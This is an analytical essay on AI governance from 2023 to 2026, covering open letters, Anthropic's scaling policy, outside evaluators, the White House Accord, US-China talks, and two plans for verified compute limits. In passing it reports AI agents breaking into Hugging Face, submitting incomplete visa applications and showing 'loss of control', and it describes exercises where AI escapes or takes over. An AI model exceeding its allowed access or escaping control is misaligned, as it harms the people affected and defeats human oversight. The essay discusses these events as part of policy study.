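| Pause letter, March 2023 | At least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | AI labs, or governments if the labs refused | The signatories wanted a verifiable pause but gave no method | No leading lab agreed to it |
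| Extinction-risk sentence, May 2023 | A global priority on reducing the risk | Nobody in particular | No method | Governments held summits and founded AI safety institutes |
| Responsible Scaling Policy, September 2023 | A pause if safeguards fell behind capabilities | Anthropic | Anthropic's own tests and reports | Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026 |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A conditional prohibition | Nobody in particular | No method | Bernie Sanders announced a bill for a permanent ban |
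| "We Must Pace the Frontier", September 2026 | Outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination on pace, and global cooperation | Anthropic, then other companies and governments | The evaluators' reports | Evaluators got broad access at Anthropic and narrower access at OpenAI |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and an oversight committee | Six companies | The auditors and the committee | The companies set dates for most of this |
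| US-China dialogue, September 2026 | An exchange of views and a channel for reporting incidents | Both governments | No inspections | The US Treasury secretary described plans to share testing methods |

The pause letter made the clearest request of the three open letters and failed most clearly. Elon Musk signed it the same month he incorporated his AI company, xAI, which released its first model that November.

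More action followed the extinction-risk sentence, although none of its signatories had asked for any particular step. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England recognizing that AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to say which risks they would consider intolerable. This is roughly the sequence Alexander describes, in which a general statement leads to a more specific one. Such steps were also easy to reverse. President Biden signed an order in October 2023 that required developers to share safety test results, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

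### Two versions of the same promise

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made three proposals in "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026. Anthropic committed to only one of them, letting outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Neither company had a detailed plan. Six days later, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. It added that no standards existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

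The details mattered to the companies. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over publication because they worried about trade secrets. Two days later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

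Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR researchers get company computers, office space and internal tools. Anthropic's staff can talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. It can remove information in a few categories set in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators get less; SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, for example, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes.

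OpenAI gave its four assessors less access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She says only two of the assessors seem to have permission to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. According to thezvi, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the information, Apollo can report the refusal.

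OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The two companies made almost the same promise in the same week but carried it out quite differently, as Dean Ball warned would happen with a prohibition. The difference does little harm here, since both versions let outsiders see more than before. At both companies, evaluators can publish unfavorable findings, but the company decides how to respond.

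Amodei's other two proposals depend on rivals and governments. OpenAI's November paper on shared capability limits addresses one of them, the pace of the whole industry, but the limits are still a proposal.

### The Accord and the dialogue

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, as President Trump ordered the government to do, and not in the sense of the October 2025 Statement. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the Accord is a single page that six companies signed voluntarily on 29 September. They agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and to have several layers of people check that the monitoring works. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Vice President JD Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies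 to regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) quotes Clayton saying the task force's first meeting had set out "a protocol and path" for implementing the Accord. The task force has 120 days to make recommendations, so they are due around the beginning of February 2027.

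By early December, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies had promised to create their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. The independent committee, which will judge whether they are keeping the Accord, is to meet by 31 January 2027.

In about two months, a one-page agreement gained dates, tasks and somebody to check them. This is good evidence that a plan can follow an agreement quickly. It was also an easy case, because the companies had only agreed to monitor what they build, not to refrain from building it. The Accord has no penalty for a company that misses a deadline. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that the task force lacked a durable strategy with congressional authorization, as Hindustan Times reported in *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

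MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force is considering mandatory incident reporting. As an example of an incident, Clayton said that Anthropic's AI agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. A legal requirement to report such incidents would go beyond anything in the Accord.

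The US-China agreement of September 2026 is closer to the Vienna Convention. The two governments agreed to discuss AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' versions, which are almost identical except that the American one has "super intelligence" where the Chinese one has "AI". Neither version limits what either country may build.

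Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke about the dialogue on 10 November, a week before a summit in Shenzhen. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them. This would help prepare for a treaty, since inspectors would need to agree on tests. But the Vienna delegates had asked for talks on limits, and Bessent said this dialogue was meant to reduce shared risks and prevent misunderstandings while the two countries compete.

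### A specific pledge that did not last

Vagueness is not the only problem with AI promises, since Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was specific and still fell short. In the first version, from September 2023, the company defined levels of dangerous capability, set out the safeguards each level required, and promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. Like the if-then plans that help people keep their resolutions, the policy named who would act and under what condition.

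In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company kept some specific commitments, including regular reports on risk.

The two-developer example explains why such a promise is hard to keep. In both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, a developer whose rival races does better by racing too, so a developer that promises to pause alone has a reason to break its promise. Anthropic's old policy had a detailed trigger, but it didn't change what rivals would do. The new condition fits the incentives better because a developer with a long lead can pause without losing first place. But it also makes a pause unlikely in a close race, when people would most need one.

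Someone could argue that the pledge worked while it lasted. It gave other companies a model, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks within eight months. Because the promise was in writing, critics of the change could also show exactly what Anthropic gave up, which they couldn't have done if the company had promised only to be responsible.

### Statements or incidents

More happened between September and December 2026 than in the three years before. One explanation is that the open letters had prepared people to act. Another is that the letters made little difference, and companies and governments responded to a run of alarming incidents and their own interests.

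Suppose residents petition unsuccessfully for three years for speed humps outside the school. Then a car knocks a child off a bicycle, and the council orders the humps within a month. The accident alone may have been enough, but perhaps the council could act so fast because the petition had already shown what people wanted.

There is plenty of evidence that incidents mattered. Boise State Public Radio notes that Altman made his promise after details emerged of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Clayton cited incidents when he discussed mandatory reporting. OpenAI was facing a lawsuit from California when it chose its assessors, and the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI itself linked the assessments to its commitments under the Accord.

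But the incidents don't explain why the companies chose these particular responses. Amodei and Altman had both signed the 2023 sentence on extinction risk. METR had been testing models for years, so Anthropic could give it an office within five weeks of the essay. When OpenAI paused its largest training run in August, it already had a framework, first published in 2023, that defined a critical level of cyber capability. The companies appear to have been prepared, though slow institution-building appears to have contributed at least as much as open letters.

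The timing is weak evidence because both explanations predict it. If the letters made later action easier, a long quiet period and then sudden action after a shock would be expected, much as Milton Friedman thought that crises bring ready-made ideas into use. The same pattern would be expected if only the shock mattered. Suppose what happened had an 80% probability under the first explanation and 70% under the second. Someone who began by thinking them equally likely should then raise the probability of the first only from 50% to 53% (0.8/1.5).

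More capable AI could also have caused everything in the sequence, without any of the events influencing the others. As models improved, more people signed letters, agents did more damage when they misbehaved, and governments paid more attention.

Historians also have difficulty telling whether the Vienna Convention led to the Montreal Protocol. British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985, two months after governments signed the convention, so either could have led to the protocol. But there is more evidence in the ozone case. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, before either event, which supports Sunstein's view that it had its own reasons to act. Historians can also compare the Vienna Convention with the climate convention, which stated its aim just as clearly but was followed by much weaker cuts.

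The history of AI since 2023 contains no such comparison. Every major developer saw the same letters and the same incidents, and no government has yet adopted a limit costly enough to test whether agreement can overcome the incentive to race. Private records might help separate the explanations. California's lawsuit, for example, could reveal internal documents showing why OpenAI agreed to give outsiders access.

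## What two detailed plans add and what they still assume

No government has accepted a limit on AI that requires a significant sacrifice, but two groups have described how governments could impose one. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026, and Scher and colleagues presented their draft treaty at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Both are implementation plans, but neither has been shown to work. Nobody has tested the inspections they call for at full scale, and both plans assume from the start that the American and Chinese governments decide to take part.

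### How Plan A would work

Plan A is a year-by-year story that runs to 2040. AI becomes the main issue in the 2028 American presidential election, and in 2029 the winner makes a deal with China. Without the deal, companies would have built superintelligence in 2030. The two governments don't trust each other, so the terms are meant to hold even if each side cheats as much as it can. Scott Alexander goes through them in *Introducing Plan A*.

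The US and Chinese governments begin with new chips. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. Both governments tell these companies to sell only to licensed customers, and each sends inspectors to check.

Next, the two governments look for the chips that companies already own. Most of these are in data centres that are hard to hide, because they are the size of small cities and use as much electricity as a power station produces. The governments find many of the others through sales records. In the paper's estimate, they could trace 98.5% of existing chips.

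The governments then move the chips to licensed data centres, where the other side's auditors can check how they are being used. Alexander says the monitoring devices would take one to two years to get ready.

Once the two governments can see what each other is training, they set a ceiling on how capable AI may become and raise it together. Companies can still train and sell AI below the ceiling. In the mid-2030s the ceiling stops rising at about the level of the best human experts, and people use those systems to work out how to align more powerful ones. The plan relies on keeping the systems contained during this period, since nobody would yet know whether to trust them.

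Progress would still be very fast under the plan. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, describes an economy that roughly doubles every year. By the mid-2030s, only 8% of Americans have paid work, and the government sends everyone a dividend. Kokotajlo's team thinks people can slow superintelligence but can't prevent it, as Axios reported, so the story ends with people building it.

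The plan also covers a collapse of the agreement. By then both countries would have many more chips than in 2029 and could race faster than before. Kokotajlo therefore wants each side to be able to destroy the other's new data centres. The United States could build its new ones in Mongolia, and China could build its own in Canada, where an attack would be less likely to start a world war. Or each could hold a switch that disables the other's machines.

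In the terms of the prisoner's dilemma, the auditors catch a lone racer, and the loss of the new data centres is the penalty.

### The chips nobody finds

Suppose China owned two million advanced chips. If inspectors traced 98.5% of them, 30,000 would be missing, and if they traced 97%, 60,000 would be. A small error in the estimate could therefore make a big difference to a secret project.

The AI Futures Project calculates that a government hiding 1.5% of its computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from it. The two governments could also adjust the speed of the legal projects to stay ahead of a secret one. But Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a secret project would probably steal ideas from the legal ones, so speeding them up would also speed up the secret project.

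Those figures come from the team's own modelling, and nobody has tried to count the world's chips in this way. Its members had different intuitions about secret projects while writing and remain quite uncertain.

Still, the calculation shows that waiting gets more dangerous after a while, partly because of hidden chips. "Wait until it is safe" leaves this out. Alexander adds that arms control agreements tend to break down, and that better chips and algorithms could eventually let a small laboratory train a dangerous system where no inspector would think to look. The authors therefore want to finish alignment work within a decade or two. A campaigner who wants to wait for a scientific consensus, however long it takes, needs some answer to these problems.

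Kokotajlo also noticed that chips smuggled into China could complicate a deal. Even if Beijing sincerely wanted one, it might not know where all the chips were, and Washington would suspect it of hiding them. He thinks the United States should either enforce its limits on chip exports or repeal them, because poorly enforced limits encourage smuggling. Officials can act on this advice now, before there is a deal.

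### The missing step

The AI Futures Project added a crash programme for verification technology after noticing the gap while drafting. If the devices take one to two years and the deal starts in 2029, engineers have to begin in 2027 or early 2028. That is before the election that produces a president who wants the deal, so a government that hasn't yet decided to do any of this would have to start the programme.

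Kokotajlo has since said that the plan doesn't strictly need the technology. Inspectors could go to every data centre today and feel whether the chips were cold. But the chips would have to stay off while engineers built new, monitored data centres, which he thinks would take six to 18 months. If the technology were ready first, most existing data centres could keep serving customers.

The technology therefore makes the deal much cheaper. Kokotajlo estimates that the first devices would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Even in the story, where the crash programme happens, companies still stop developing AI for about six months in 2029 while the two governments set up the inspections.

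Another gap, which readers found after publication, is that little of importance happens in the story before the deal with China. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he may regret this. The AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that domestic concerns might drive AI policy more than rivalry with China does, and Kokotajlo partly agreed. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same, because China is more likely to take the request seriously from a government that has already accepted some of the burden.

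His own forecast gives him another reason to start early. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. If that happens, a 2029 deal meant to prevent rapid acceleration would come too late. The story's timetable better fits the forecast of his co-author Thomas Larsen, who led the project and puts the middle of his range at 2030.

Drafting the scenario exposed the missing technology, but the order of the political steps changed only after outside criticism. By Kokotajlo's own account, he and his co-authors had spent most of a year on the scenario and still got the order wrong. This is a good argument for publishing a detailed plan, because nobody could have found the mistake in a one-sentence aim.

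### A government that chooses well

The biggest assumption in Plan A, as Alexander openly says, is that the American government makes good choices. Everyone else in the story behaves naturally, including foreign governments that try to thwart the United States when they have a reason to. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the story "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend".

The AI Futures Project's own test allows an actor to ignore its incentives if the author explains why, but here the actor that does so is the most important one. A councillor could write an excellent account of how speed humps would work that starts the morning after the council votes for them. It would help the county engineer a lot, but it would be much less useful to a resident who wanted to know how to win the vote.

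The government would also have to keep making good decisions. The United States holds presidential elections in 2032 and 2036, during the plan, and each new president could abandon it.

The authors have run about 100 tabletop exercises, and around ten began with the United States and China having informally agreed to something like Plan A. Those games went better on average. But in roughly two of them, the governments limited computing power without making research transparent, and made little progress on alignment. A new administration then let companies race again, and AI took over. In another game, people solved alignment, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

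We can't estimate how often the plan would succeed from ten games run by its authors. The failures are more informative because they show how much depends on who is in office. Kokotajlo thinks that, once adopted, the plan is most likely to fail because regulators approve a dangerous system by mistake, probably in the early years. He thinks the next most likely cause is that the deal breaks down, perhaps over something unrelated to AI, such as a war over Taiwan.

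### A treaty that stops training

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is stricter. Countries would stop making general AI more capable until researchers had solved the problems that make superintelligence dangerous, which Scher's group thinks could take decades. People could keep using existing models, and companies could still develop specialized systems such as self-driving cars.

The United States and China would lead the coalition and sit on its governing council. Nearly every other country would need to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

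Earlier, Dean Ball asked how a law could define superintelligence. The draft defines it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector could safely test. But the draft also treats any unauthorized training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so an inspector only has to measure how much computing the training uses. This would forbid some harmless training, as Ball feared, but the authors accept this because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins.

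The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². To enforce these limits, it would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full rated speed, they would take about two years to reach the upper limit, so the rule makes a large secret run very slow. But they could pass the lower limit in about a week. Somebody with a small, legal cluster could therefore do training that needs approval without asking for it, and the coalition would have to find out some other way.

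Limiting chips isn't enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations to train now would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would need approval to train it. The treaty would therefore also ban some AI research. Scher and colleagues say they dislike this ban but think the training limits would fail without it.

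Checking for forbidden research is harder than counting chips. The coalition would use intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only approved methods, since a new method would be a sign of forbidden research.

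If a country broke the rules, the others would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions and could escalate to other ways of disrupting its project. Countries outside the treaty would have trouble buying AI chips.

The paper acknowledges other drawbacks besides the risk of authoritarianism. The world would give up some benefits of more capable AI, and the United States would lose its technological lead. Inspectors might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would lose money.

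| | Plan A | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | The United States and China, then other countries with large AI programmes or parts of the chip industry | The United States and China, then almost every other country |
| Main steps | License new chips, trace old ones, move them to audited data centres, and raise a shared ceiling | Trace chips, ban large training runs and some research, and wait until researchers have solved the main problems |
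| Reasons to comply | Each side avoids losing the race, companies keep selling AI, and a cheat loses its new data centres | Leaders fear extinction, members get access to AI for permitted uses, and outsiders face sanctions |
| Verification | Auditors, monitoring devices and published research | Inspectors with access to chips, intelligence agencies and interviews with researchers |
| Political route | A president elected in 2028 proposes the deal, though Kokotajlo would now begin with American regulation | Governments start with small steps to build confidence and add stricter ones as political will grows |
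| Fallback | Each side destroys the other's new data centres, which slows any new race | Members disrupt the violator's project, or give up the treaty if they think a secret project is about to win |

Both plans could satisfy the Statement on Superintelligence, but they recommend opposite policies on research. Plan A would make AI companies publish how they train their models, so that outsiders could spot dangerous work and rivals could catch up. Scher and colleagues would ban much of that research because it makes training limits less effective. Two people who signed the Statement could support different plans and each think the other's would lead to disaster.

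They also differ in the risk that hidden chips pose. In Plan A, secret projects have to catch up with legal ones that keep improving. Under the treaty, legal projects stop improving, so even a slow secret project would eventually overtake them. Kokotajlo gives this as one reason to prefer Plan A to a complete shutdown. Scher and colleagues agree that the danger exists, and say world leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of ending the treaty.

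### Objections that more detail could answer

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A argued that controls on large data centres might not be enough, because researchers could discover an algorithm so efficient that a superintelligence would run on modest hardware. The commenter wanted governments to restrict what AI researchers can tell each other, as they do with nuclear weapons research.

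One author replied that such restrictions would have some benefits but would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, and that he was open to them if the political will appeared. Another reply pointed out a problem with the commenter's own proposal. If American and Chinese officials watched each other's laboratories and kept the results secret, both governments would learn about any very efficient algorithm. Each could then run it without the other being able to find out.

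This argument is mainly about detail, and the participants made progress by asking what would happen next, but they didn't settle it. The answer depends on how likely an efficient algorithm is, which nobody knows. Neither plan would work if such an algorithm could run on ordinary computers.

Surveillance is another common complaint. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander says several people called the plan's chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". He replies that the rules exist so that both America and China know where the chips are. Scher and colleagues answer a similar objection by pointing out that the United States already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts what scientists may publish about nuclear weapons.

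More detail would help here too, because the threat to privacy depends on what inspectors can see. Plan A would make public what happens in the data centres that train AI but keep customers' conversations private. Kokotajlo would also like engineers to build an auditing device that reports only whether a company has broken the rules. The draft treaty is harder to defend on privacy, because officials would have to track what individual researchers work on.

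Other critics object to the future the plan aims for. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* predicts that attempting the plan would fail by the planners' own standards and would destroy things the critic personally values. Better inspections can't answer the second complaint. Detail may even have created some opposition, since people who would happily have signed a statement about slowing down can reject a plan because of its ending. Kokotajlo says many readers were "really freaked out" by the ending, in which AI transforms human life, and part of him wishes the team had left it out.

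### Objections that detail can't answer

Friedman makes the most serious objection in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. The American and Chinese governments may both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who should be ahead. Plan A would give China access to American algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier. These are the terms most likely to attract Beijing, and so the ones Washington is most likely to reject. But if the deal kept America far ahead, Beijing would regard it as containment.

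Kokotajlo has partial answers. The United States would keep its lead in computing power throughout the plan. He also thinks AI companies' security is so poor that China is probably getting their algorithms already, so publishing them would not give away much. And he thinks Americans should fear what an uncontrolled race could do to their own democracy, whatever China does.

A version of the two-developer example shows when this would be enough. If both race, each gets 2, and if both pause, they get 8 between them, which they can divide however they like. Any division that gives each more than 2 is better for both than racing, so they have plenty of room to bargain, and a good draft could help them find a fair division. But suppose the American government expects to win the race and values it at 6, while the Chinese government also expects to do well and values it at 3. Together they now want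 at least 9, and there are only 8 to divide. No draft can satisfy both unless at least one government lowers its estimate of what it would get from racing.

Kokotajlo's description of the two governments seems to fit the second case. He thinks Chinese leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously and believe time is on their side. He expects them to refuse a deal as long as they hold both views. He also suspects the United States will ultimately be less willing than China to make a deal, because it is ahead.

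Detail can still make some difference to political will. A government that would accept a deal if it could catch cheats may agree once somebody shows it how. Cheap monitoring devices also reduce what it would have to give up. But Scher and colleagues write that "there is not yet political will" for their treaty. They believe leaders would act if they understood the danger, but the treaty's 10²⁴ limit doesn't support that prediction about how people would behave.

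### Why recommend a plan with long odds

Kokotajlo's team puts the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. Kokotajlo cites about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if they do, and compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone. On these figures, the chance that governments adopt such a plan and avoid total catastrophe is about 4–17% (0.05 × 0.85 to 0.2 × 0.85).

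Kokotajlo recommends the plan anyway because he thinks the alternatives are worse. AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* is subtitled "The least bad plan we currently know of". He thinks that under current conditions AI systems are more likely than not to turn against humans. If the risk without the plan is 55%, adopting it would cut that risk by 40 percentage points. Even if publishing the plan raised the chance of adoption only from 10% to 11%, it would reduce the overall risk by 0.4 percentage points, which is a 1 in 250 chance of preventing a catastrophe.

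Someone who shares his view of the danger could reasonably spend a year on that. The argument won't persuade Ball, who thinks the danger is tiny and would see mostly drawbacks. It also doesn't settle whether another plan would have been a better use of the year. One commenter preferred to limit the supply of computing power and let research continue, and thought this alone might provide 15 to 30 more years.

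Kokotajlo also expects the political options to change. The Trump administration opposed most AI regulation but then moved quickly to restrict one of Anthropic's models over fears that users could bypass its safeguards. In August he told Lawfare he was encouraged that about 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition calling for governments to be able to slow AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had broadly endorsed it.

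His tabletop exercises give him another reason. In a fair number of them, the American and Chinese players suddenly agreed to shut down AI, usually after a system had escaped, and usually too late. He doesn't expect real governments to follow Plan A as written. He told 80,000 Hours that "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable", and that people who have already worked through the problem will improvise better.

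This is a good reason to write the plan, but a weaker reason to call it a solution. The parts that would help most in a sudden crisis, such as monitoring devices and an accurate count of chips, take the longest to prepare. Either government could begin that work without waiting for the US-China dialogue to produce an agreement on inspections, and the work would be useful under both plans.
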